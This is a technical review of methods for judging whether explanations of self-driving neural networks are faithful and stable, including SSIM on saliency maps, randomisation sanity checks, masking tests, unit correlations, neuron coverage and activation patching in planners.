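- luminance: (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σ_A σ_B + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)
- structure: (σ_AB + C₃) / (σ_A σ_B + C₃)

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ is its standard deviation and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches are bright in the same places. The first factor compares the patches' mean brightness, the second compares how much their brightness varies, and the third compares the pattern in which it varies. The small constants prevent division by zero. If C₃ is half of C₂, the last two factors merge into (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder,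 Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses this form.

For the maps (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1), both means are 0.5, the variances are 0.25 and 0.17, and the covariance is 0.20. Without the constants, SSIM is 2 × 0.20 / (0.25 + 0.17), or about 0.95. The table compares the first map with others.

| Second map | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1), slightly blurred | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
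| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), same place, half as bright | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), moved by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), reversed | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last row shows that SSIM can be negative, although driving studies usually describe it as running from 0 to 1. The second row matters more in practice. VisualBackProp rescales each map by its brightest pixel, so if noise creates one very bright pixel, the rest of the map gets darker and the score falls, even though the map still highlights the same objects.

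Dark areas also have a large effect on the score. Saliency maps are often mostly black, and two black patches score exactly 1 because only the constants remain in the formula. If 90% of the patches are black in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, the average is still 0.9. But faint speckle can greatly lower the score of an empty patch. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009 for maps between 0 and 1, speckle with a standard deviation of 0.03 in one of the maps cuts the score by at least half, though a person would hardly see it. Two networks can therefore get different scores because one has emptier maps, even if they resist noise equally well. This could affect Farsang's comparison, in which some networks' maps marked only the road and others' also marked irrelevant scenery.

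*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) uses the same score on 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy maps for summer and 1,600 for winter. That many pairs makes the average precise, but it doesn't show how similar the maps need to be. For one of the small-car models that Clement and colleagues tested, the similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.67 as the noise increased, and the car still didn't crash. In closed-loop tests, both maps must also come from the same frame, because noise soon changes the car's position and the score would otherwise include the effect of the changed view.

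Even in a careful test, SSIM can't detect when a saliency map fails to explain the network's behavior. If a method marks the same patch of road whatever the network does, maps A and B are identical, so every factor equals 1 and SSIM is 1 at any level of noise.

### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for methods whose maps depend little on the network. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network can recognise new images, so a method that explained the original network should now produce a very different map. They used SSIM as one of their measures, but a high score is a bad sign here because it means the map stayed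 similar when the network changed.

The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, changed as it should, and so did Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The positive and negative scores within that outline were no longer related to the original ones, but a viewer who saw only the scores' absolute values would have missed this.

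The group also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that doesn't depend on any network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. This is a particular problem for driving because lane markings and kerbs are among the sharpest edges in a road scene, so an edge detector would highlight much of what an engineer hopes to see.

This study did not test VisualBackProp. By design, VisualBackProp's maps do not change when any layer after the convolutional ones is randomised. A further test would be needed to see how randomising the convolutional weights as well affects them. Some informal evidence suggests these weights matter. Bojarski's group drew maps at several points during training and saw them gradually settle on the lane markings.

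*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case for these checks by finding that their results depend on the task. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a saliency method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network, because nothing else is there. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

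Binder's group found that rewarding a low SSIM after randomisation unfairly favours noisy methods, because random speckle has a covariance close to zero with any other map and so scores almost perfectly. The group compared the check with an occlusion test, which blurs highlighted regions and measures the effect on the output, and found that the two tests ranked methods differently. Guided Backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation check but clearly beat the gradient under occlusion.

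They also argued that a good map should keep some of its features after randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make the grass relevant, whether its weights are trained or random. The same argument partly supports VisualBackProp. Its dark areas are roughly those where the convolutional layers responded weakly, and they are probably more trustworthy than its bright areas, which show what was available to the recurrent network but not which features it used. Dark areas can still matter, though, because the absence of a feature, such as a missing lane marking, can also influence steering.

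Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, which passed because the maps before and after randomisation had little similarity. Given Binder's results, passing is one piece of evidence among several and a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Maps that change while the output does not

A map can also fail in the opposite way, by changing too easily. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for a disturbance δ that would change the map as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε or changing the label the network gave the image. They tested image classifiers on 512 photographs. In one example, the network correctly recognised a lorry before and after the disturbance, but the highlighted area of the map moved from the lorry to a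 cloud above it.

A deliberate attacker creates these disturbances, unlike fog or camera noise, but random changes also affected the maps. When the group randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. If the scale was the usual 0 to 255, this noise had about a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise with variance 0.1 in Farsang's tests. The overall shape of the maps didn't change much, however, so a tester who compared whole maps instead of counting top pixels would call them fairly stable.

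The mathematics is simplest for a gradient map. In a linear model with output w·x, the gradient is w for every image, so no disturbance can change the map. In a deep network, a small disturbance δ changes the map by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the output's sensitivity to each pixel changes. An attacker can choose thousands of tiny pixel changes whose effects on the map add up. For 1,000 small images, the group found that the direction that most changes the map is usually nearly perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction, so a network's predictions can be stable while its maps are fragile, or the reverse.

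Ghorbani's group cautioned that an unstable saliency map doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is faulty. The gradients at x and x + δ may both be correct, in which case the network's local sensitivity really has changed and the maps accurately show that change.

VisualBackProp is probably less prone to this problem. It uses activations, which change continuously with the image, while the gradient of this type of network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. It also averages over many feature maps, which smooths out noise. But because this stability comes from the method, a high SSIM with VisualBackProp is weaker evidence about the driving model than the same score with a gradient map.

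In driving, the result of such a test also depends on the threshold for stable behaviour, because noise nearly always changes a steering angle a little, even when it would leave a label unchanged. If larger changes in steering count as stable, the map will more often seem to change for no reason.

### Removing or moving the highlighted regions

The most direct test of faithfulness is to alter the highlighted regions and see whether the steering changes. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, did this for VisualBackProp on PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network. They selected the pixels above a threshold in each map, widened these regions by 30 pixels and slid them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, this changed the steering almost as much as sliding the whole image.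 Sliding only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that VisualBackProp found regions that mattered to PilotNet, even though the method ignores the final layers that compute the steering output. The result may not hold for recurrent networks, because PilotNet has no memory of earlier frames. The test also didn't compare VisualBackProp with a simpler method, such as an edge detector. An edge detector's output, widened by 30 pixels, might cover the same lane markings and do just as well.

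Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested individual image regions. Their network divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight before passing them to the part that steers. The weights therefore affect the decision directly, whereas a VisualBackProp map is drawn afterwards and has no effect on it.

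Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over the image, placing more where the attention weights were high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On two sets of recorded drives, they removed 62% and 58% of the blobs from the map because blacking them out made no real difference. Attention didn't harm accuracy. On the first set, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 without it.

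A noise test would miss these spurious blobs. If most of them stayed in place when the image became noisy, the map would get a high SSIM even though more than half of what it highlighted had no measurable effect on the steering.

The true share of irrelevant blobs may be lower than 62%, because blacking out one region at a time misses cues that can replace each other. If the left and right lane markings each give enough information to steer, removing only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Black patches are also unlike anything in the training images, so some of the change in steering may be a reaction to the patch itself. Binder's group replaced regions with a blurred copy to reduce this problem. Kim and Canny also measured the loss of accuracy against a human driver's steering, so a blob that misled the network might count as irrelevant because removing it would improve the prediction.

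### Attention weights in driving transformers

Many newer driving models contain a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much information each patch draws from the others. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map, but the map can be hard to interpret. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024), the raw weights of a model that predicts driving actions highlighted flower beds and a distant sign. Masking the parts with the highest raw weights also affected the output less than masking the parts other methods picked out, which suggests that raw weights are not a reliable guide to what the model uses.

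One reason is that by a transformer's last layer, the patch that shows a pedestrian already contains information from other patches. A high attention weight on that patch in the last layer therefore doesn't prove that the pedestrian's own pixels determined the output.

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained the weights to fall on objects that people consider relevant. Their starting point was CIL++, a model with three cameras and a four-layer transformer. Even when it drove perfectly, its attention maps were unreadable. The researchers used the CARLA simulator to make masks of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, lane markings and road borders, and added a penalty to the training:

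penalty = Σ M_j log(M_j / A_j)

M_j is the share of the mask in patch j, and A_j is the average attention weight on that patch in the last layer. The full version includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the mask equally covers the first two of four patches, attention spread evenly over all four gives a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, and attention split equally between the first two gives zero. The model needs the masks only during training.

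| Training | Trips completed (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours, unguided | 41 ± 8 | 60 ± 5 |
| 14 hours, guided | 79 ± 13 | 86 ± 8 |
| 14 hours, guided with flawed masks | 71 ± 6 | 80 ± 7 |
| 55 hours, unguided | 70 ± 5 | 36 ± 4 |
| 55 hours, guided | 73 ± 6 | 58 ± 5 |

The 14-hour and 55-hour models drove in different towns under different rules, so only rows with the same amount of training can be compared. Guidance helped most when there was little data. With 55 hours, the difference in completed trips is within the spread of the results, but the guided model committed fewer offences, which raised its driving score.

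The better closed-loop driving is evidence that the penalty changed something useful in the model, but the evidence about the explanations is much weaker. Porres's group judged the maps by eye, and since the training had pushed the weights towards objects that people chose, agreement with human judgement was almost guaranteed. In one scene, both models braked correctly for a pedestrian, but only the guided model's map marked the pedestrian clearly. The unguided model must also have used some information about the pedestrian to brake, so the readability of a map doesn't show whether the decision was well founded. The group did not mask regions to test faithfulness, and it added noise only to the training masks, so the experiment didn't measure whether the maps stay the same when the camera image is noisy.

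### Attribution for planners with several cameras

Kim and Canny's masking test had one camera and one steering value to deal with. Many current planners take images from six cameras and output a path several seconds long. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, extended masking to three of them: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. The method cuts all six images into small regions and looks for a set of regions S that does well on two measures:

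- Keep only S and blank out the rest. The new path should stay close to the original.
- Remove S and keep the rest. The new path should move far from the original.

Using both measures helps with the two lane markings. Removing one marking may change nothing, but keeping it as one of the few remaining regions may preserve the path, so it can still score well on the first measure. Testing every possible set of regions would take far too long, so the method first ranks large groups of neighbouring regions, adding at each step the group that most improves the combined score. It then ranks the small regions within each group.

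To measure faithfulness, the group restored regions to a blank input in order of rank. The insertion score measures how quickly this brought back the original path, and higher is better. The deletion score comes from removing regions in the same order, and lower is better. The comparison included RISE, which masks regions at random, and EAGLE, which runs the full step-by-step search without grouping.

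| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Yang's method | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Yang's method | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
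| GenAD | Yang's method | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

Yang and colleagues say their method is much closer to EAGLE than to RISE in faithfulness. This holds for most of the table, but on UniAD's insertion score their method is closer to RISE. The test also favours both search methods, because they choose regions by the effect of keeping and removing them, which is also what the scores measure.

Even so, this measures faithfulness far more directly than judging a map by eye. It measures faithfulness to the planner's own path, whether or not that path is safe, so a planner that heads for a parked van can still have a very faithful map. The group also found that how a map spreads over the six images is modestly related to collision risk. All of this work used recorded drives and did not test whether the maps stay the same when the images are noisy.

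Computing time is one obstacle to such a test. A study with 1,600 pairs of images needs 3,200 maps. VisualBackProp takes 2 milliseconds per map, so it could produce them all in under seven seconds. Yang's method would need about ten days for BridgeAD and 47 days for UniAD if it processed the samples one at a time. A smaller sample would be practical, and it would let a tester repeat the keep-and-remove test on the noisy images to check whether the regions that determined the path before the noise was added still determine it.

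## Testing what the network's internal activity represents

VisualBackProp does not cover the recurrent network that computes the steering, but researchers can examine that network directly. They record its neural activity, the values its units take from frame to frame while the car drives, and look for units whose values change with something recognisable, such as a bend in the road. Some studies also change the units' values to see whether the output changes.

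### Plotting each unit along the road

Farsang and colleagues recorded every unit during closed-loop drives in VISTA. They took the car's path as seen from above and plotted each unit's value along it, which makes it easy to see whether a unit rises on left bends, for example. To put a number on the match, they calculated the correlation between a unit's values x and the road's curvature c:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(c − c̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²)

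A bar marks an average over the drive. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The group took the absolute value because a unit that falls on every left bend follows the road as closely as one that rises. They then averaged these values over all units.

Suppose a road runs straight, bends left, straightens, bends right and straightens again. If left bends count as positive, its curvature at five points might be 0, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and 0 per metre.

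| Unit | Values at the five points | Correlation | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the curvature | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B, roughly opposite | 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| C, left bends only | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| D, any bend | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For unit B, the average value is 0.5, the products of the deviations add up to −1.0, and the squared deviations add up to 0.18 for the unit and 8 for the road. The correlation is therefore −1.0 / √(0.18 × 8), or −0.83. The network's score is the average of the last column, 0.66.

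Unit D rises on every bend, which is useful for deciding when to slow down, but it scores 0 because the left and right bends cancel out. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), which studied a small robot parking itself, used an older method that would have detected this pattern. It compared each unit with the motor command over separate stretches of time and distinguished units that move with the command, move against it, or switch between the two, as D does.

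### Correlation by construction

Farsang's networks output road curvature, and the car follows that output. A unit whose activity matches the road's curvature therefore also matches the network's own prediction. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* correlates each unit with the network's final predictions over a 1-kilometre drive, rather than with the road. If a network swerved along a straight road, its units could still score highly by matching the swerves. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) likewise compares hidden units with the steering command of a racing network.

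Units that feed the steering output will correlate with it almost regardless of what they represent. In the simplest case, the output is the sum of n units that vary independently and by the same amount. Each unit's correlation with the output is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four units, 0.23 for 19 and 0.13 for 64. Real units share inputs and often vary together, so their correlations can be much higher, reaching 1 if all the units vary identically.

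This also makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes. *Synaptic Activation* reports that adding units to some networks, to match the number of trainable parameters in others, made them less interpretable. It attributes this to small networks having to learn more meaningful features per unit. The same result could also occur because each unit in a network of 64 normally contributes less to the output than each unit in a network of 19.

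A high correlation between a unit's activity and the road's curvature doesn't show that the unit affects the steering. A unit with no outgoing connections could track the curvature perfectly. The correlation also doesn't show what the unit responds to in the image, which might be the lane markings or the shadow of a guard rail that runs beside them.

A network that produces the same output as a trained one but has learned nothing can show how much of the match between internal activity and behaviour comes from the output alone. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) made this comparison for maze navigation and video games. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted mix of units that best matches a weighted mix of behaviour measures, then the next best pair, and so on. In trained networks, the first ten pairs all had correlations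 above 0.7. A randomised network forced to produce exactly the same actions still matched the behaviour in the first three pairs, but the correlations fell sharply after that.

Road curvature is a single quantity, so a correlation with it is probably more like those first three pairs, which needed no learning, than the later ones. The study also tested for causation by randomising only the most strongly matched dimensions. This left most of the activity intact, but the agent explored no better than the baseline. Driving studies that report activity correlations would be more convincing with both checks.

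### Principal components

Principal component analysis analyzes all the units together, treating the activity of 19 units at each moment as a point in a space with 19 axes. It finds the direction in which these points spread out most, called the first component, and calculates how much of the total variance lies along it. For two units, this share is 100% if their values are always equal, because the points then lie on a line, and 50% if they vary independently by the same amount.

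*Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) applied this kind of testing to four networks that steered a Toyota Prius around a private track at 16 km/h. One was a neural circuit policy (NCP), a small, sparsely connected recurrent network with four layers, modelled loosely on a worm's nervous system.

| Network | Units | Share of the first component |
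|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a widely used recurrent network | 64 | 51% |
| CT-RNN, a continuous-time recurrent network | 64 | 60% |
| Convolutional network without memory | 1,100 | 83% |
| NCP | 19 | 92% |

Hasani excluded the steering output from this analysis. This removes the most obvious circularity, but the analysis still includes the units that feed the output. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, a related journal article by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), shows the analysis for the LSTM and the NCP with and without the output.

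The 92% is the share of the variance in the units' activity that one component explains, although Hasani's thesis describes it as a share of the driving profile. A network whose units all copied the brightness of the image would score 100% without being able to steer. One unit with a very wide range can also dominate the result unless the researcher rescales the units first. The percentage therefore measures how simple the activity is, and linking that activity to the road takes a separate comparison. Hasani did this by plotting the components along the track. Only the NCP's first component took different values on bends and on straight stretches, while its second followed finer corrections. This is better evidence than the percentage, but it relies on visual inspection of the plots.

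In the thesis, Hasani also interprets single units in the NCP. One unit became active on left turns and another on right turns. A third stayed active on straight road and switched off on left turns. Hasani concluded that these interpretations open up the black box and significantly increase confidence in using such networks for safety-critical driving. That seems too strong, because the car drove one loop anticlockwise, so each bend came with the same scenery and roughly the same light. A unit that responded to a row of trees could look like a left-turn unit. Testing the label would mean changing the unit's value and checking whether the car turned less. Elsewhere in the thesis, Hasani did remove units and measure the loss of accuracy, but in LSTM networks trained on other kinds of sequential data.

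### Decision trees for single units

Plots leave the labelling to the person looking at them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, automated it with decision trees, which predict a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the network drive, and record each unit's value along with the true state of the car, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading error.
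2. For each unit, train a decision tree to predict the unit's value from the state.
3. Read each route through the tree as a rule. One might be "if the car is more than 20 centimetres right of the centre and pointing further right, this unit is near 0.8".
4. Train a classifier to work backwards from the unit's value to the rule, because a real car may not know its true state.

The mutual information gap measures how much the network concentrates information about each rule in a single unit. It takes the information that the best unit carries about whether the rule applies, subtracts the information carried by the second-best unit, and divides by the most that any unit could carry. If a rule applies half the time, that maximum is 1 bit, so a best unit with 0.8 bits and a second-best unit with 0.3 would give a gap of 0.5. The full formula also corrects for overlap between rules. If the gap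 is large, an engineer can monitor a driving situation by watching one unit.

Wang's group tested six kinds of small network on lane-following in the VISTA driving simulator. The neural circuit policy (NCP) had a gap of 0.39, while the others had gaps between 0.14 and 0.20. One of the NCP's units made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane centre. However, the GRU, another recurrent network, had slightly fewer and shorter rules than the NCP, so the ranking depends on the measure.

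The group checked whether networks with larger gaps also had shorter rules, relying on an earlier user study that found people respond faster to shorter explanations and prefer them. It did not ask people whether they understood the rules. On the driving task, the rank correlations were 0.66 for the number of rules and 0.77 for their length. With only six networks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, in either direction, about one time in ten.

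More fundamentally, a tree can use only the variables it receives. If a unit responds to a shadow on the right-hand side of the road, but the tree's only inputs are the car's position and heading, the tree will describe the unit in terms of position and heading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the variables people choose may not capture what a network has learned. They also point out that their rules describe a single moment, so a unit that tracks how long the car has been drifting would be hard to describe.

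### Neuron coverage

Software engineers use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, to find parts they haven't tested. This is little help with a neural network, because almost any image runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting units instead:

neuron coverage = units that exceed a threshold for at least one test image / all units

Coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of test images pushes above the threshold, so 15 of 19 units gives 79%. *DeepTest* (2017) applied this measure to self-driving cars, testing how altered images affect the values inside the network. The reasoning is that if a foggy copy of a street scene activates units that no earlier image did, it uses a new part of the network and may expose new faults.

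Researchers soon proposed finer versions. One, described in *TensorFuzz* (2018), divides the range of values each unit took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another checks whether the tests push a unit's value above or below set bounds.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that high coverage means good testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and reports that unusual faults still turned up after coverage was complete. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7% of one network and 83.6% of another. Because coverage also changes with the choice of threshold, no fixed percentage can serve as a pass mark.

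Searching for images that raise coverage may also be a poor way to find defects. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) discuss an earlier finding that such searches uncovered fewer defects, and improved robustness less, than gradient-based methods, which calculate the change to an image that would most affect the output. But in their own experiments, retraining on images from gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-based searches had found, which suggests that the two approaches find different defects.

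Newer coverage measures also have problems. Adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't affect it. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that NLC, a leading recent measure, breaks both rules. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines neuron coverage for language models.

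For driving, the main weakness of coverage is that it counts activity regardless of its cause. Test images could activate every unit of the network that brakes for the dashboard lamp. But if the lamp were lit in every image with a pedestrian, the tests would not reveal that the network was responding to the lamp instead of the pedestrian.

### Splitting a planner's state into concepts

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) search for meaningful units and intervene on them in two planners, GTRS and iPAD. Both planners score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Just before scoring, each planner has a list of numbers, x, that summarises the scene for each candidate path.

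Single numbers in x are hard to name because one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in terms of units that, ideally, each stand for one concept. An encoder turns x into a new list z and keeps only its k largest values, setting the rest to zero. A matrix D then turns z back into an approximation of the original, x̂ = Dz. Training minimises the reconstruction error

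L = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

over N examples, while the planner itself stays fixed. An extra term revives units that have been inactive for a long time.

This objective rewards accurate copying with few active units. It doesn't refer to cars or roads, so someone still has to work out what each unit means. Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated each unit most strongly, grouped units that were active together, and traced their influence back to regions of the camera image. They found groups for junctions and lane markings, for following other vehicles, and for straight roads. They did not expect to name every unit, and they warn that the image maps can mislead, for instance when a unit responds to lighting or to the car's own speed.

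One scene shows why a unit's activity and its influence need separate measurements. The road had yellow markings of the kind found at left turns, and the unit for these markings was highly active. But the planner had chosen to go straight, and the unit's influence on that choice was negative. A plot of activity alone would show that the planner represented a possible left turn, but not how this affected the choice.

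The researchers compared 12 autoencoders for GTRS and chose one with 256 units, of which up to 64 could be active at once. It reproduced 99.5% of the variance in x. Larger versions tended to spread information such as the car's speed across several units, which made the units harder to interpret.

### Changing one concept at a time

To measure whether a unit affects a head, Motzkus and Bernhard replace its value with its average over the dataset, leave all the other units alone and see how much the head's output moves. This is called activation patching. The effect of unit i on head h is

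I(h, i) = average over examples of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

Suppose patching a unit lowers the predicted collision score from 0.9 to 0.6 in one scene and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 in another. The absolute differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the effect is their mean, 0.2. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

Patching every unit separately takes a lot of computation, so they first estimate all the effects at once by multiplying each unit's distance from its average by the head's sensitivity to that unit. They then patch only the most promising units and, for each head, keep those whose effect is large enough relative to the strongest one.

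Patching, unlike correlation, tests whether a unit affects the rest of the network. A unit with no outgoing connections scores zero, however closely its activity tracks the road. Patching doesn't show what a unit represents, though. The result shows that unit 58 affects a score, but the label "car ahead" is still based on the scenes that people looked at.

The units for a car ahead affected every head in GTRS. Some of these links make sense, because a car in front limits progress and creates a risk of collision. On paths likely to hit that car, the same units affected the collision heads much more strongly, as they should. But unit 58 also affected the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at lights, so the planner has probably learned to treat a close car ahead as a sign of a traffic light. This resembles the network that learned to brake for the dashboard lamp. The shortcut could fail at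 a red light with no queue, or behind a driver who runs the light.

The other planner, iPAD, had a different fault. Removing its rear camera image did not change the units' activity, and its predictions had no measurable sensitivity to that camera. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data may ignore the rear view too. This would look like a strength in a noise test, because the model's output would stay the same however badly a tester corrupted the rear image. But a model that ignores the rear camera would also miss a fast car approaching from behind.

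### Switching off three units

Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They fixed unit 177 at zero because it had a negative influence on several heads, and did the same to two related units, 59 and 71. They scored the planner with EPDMS, a NAVSIM driving metric that combines safety, rule-following and progress. The original planner scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496, because its reconstruction isn't perfect, and fixing the three units at zero raised it to 0.593.

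| Measure | With autoencoder | Three units off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision within bounds | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 | +0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

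This is direct evidence that the three units affect the driving, which none of the correlation studies provides. It is weaker evidence that the researchers found and removed a mistaken concept, because the planner may simply have become more cautious. Progress fell by about a sixth, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard also interpret the change as trading progress for safety. In their examples, the altered planner replaced risky, fast paths with moderate ones that kept to the lane.

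Another reason for caution is that the planner's score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the eight of 12 autoencoders that reproduced at least 98% of the variance in x. The best of these, with 1,024 units, beat the original planner's score of 0.524 even though no units were switched off. Small reconstruction errors evidently change which path the planner chooses, sometimes for the better. The score of 0.593 is still higher than all of these, but a stronger test would be to switch off many random sets of three units and count how often the score rises as much. Motzkus and Bernhard report results for only one set.

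The intervention didn't address the traffic-light shortcut, because unit 58 was not among the three units. NAVSIM could hardly have measured an improvement anyway, because the planner already scored 0.999 on traffic lights and its traffic-light head gives the highest score when a scene contains no light. Testing the shortcut would require scenes that separate the two cues, such as a red light with no car waiting.

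Motzkus and Bernhard removed whole camera images but did not test the units under noise, fog or blur, so it is also unclear whether the concepts are stable. They suggest monitoring the units under controlled changes to the input, which their method would make fairly simple. A tester could run the same scene with and without noise, check whether the same units remain among the k most active, and repeat the patching on the noisy version. If unit 58 stayed active but no longer affected the collision score, the concept would look stable even though the planner was using it differently.

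It is also unclear whether the higher score would mean better driving on a road. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but they measured it on NAVSIM, which they call an open-loop benchmark. In a simulator where other vehicles react, a planner that makes a sixth less progress might avoid more collisions, or it might block a junction and cause new ones.

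## Comparing networks on all the measures at once

Three related lane-keeping studies combined driving tests, saliency maps and recordings of internal activity on the same networks. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* began this work in 2020 with a real car. Farsang and colleagues continued it in the VISTA simulator in 2024, and Farsang and Grosu compared a wider range of recurrent units in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* in 2026. The researchers hoped to show that small networks modelled on nerve cells resist noise and are easier to explain. Their results can also be used to check whether the measures rank the networks in the same order.

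### Electrical and chemical synapses

In a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), an equation sets how fast each unit's internal state changes at every moment, and a program solves the equation in small steps. The 2020 network took six steps per camera frame.

The equations treat a nerve cell as an electrical circuit. Each unit has a voltage x, which leaks back towards a resting value e₀ at a rate set by the leak conductance g₀. Every incoming connection, or synapse, adds a current. Farsang and colleagues compared two kinds. In an electrical synapse, the current depends on the difference between the sending unit's value yⱼ and x:

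dx/dt = g₀(e₀ − x) + Σ gⱼ(yⱼ − x)

In a chemical synapse, the sending unit opens channels, and the open channels pull x towards a fixed value eⱼ:

dx/dt = g₀(e₀ − x) + Σ gⱼ S(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ)(eⱼ − x)

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so S(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ) is the probability that the channels are open. The conductance gⱼ sets the strength of the synapse.

Collecting the terms in x shows how the two differ. The state moves towards a target at a rate equal to the total conductance. The unit's time constant, which is the time the state takes to cover about 63% of the distance to the target, is therefore 1 divided by that total. Suppose a unit has a single synapse, with g₀ = 1 and g₁ = 4 per second, e₀ = 0 and e₁ = 1.

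| Synapse and input | Time constant | Value the unit settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical, y = 0.5 | 0.2 s | 0.4 |
| Electrical, y = 10 | 0.2 s | 8 |
| Chemical, channels closed | 1 s | 0 |
| Chemical, channels half open | 0.33 s | 0.67 |
| Chemical, channels fully open | 0.2 s | 0.8 |

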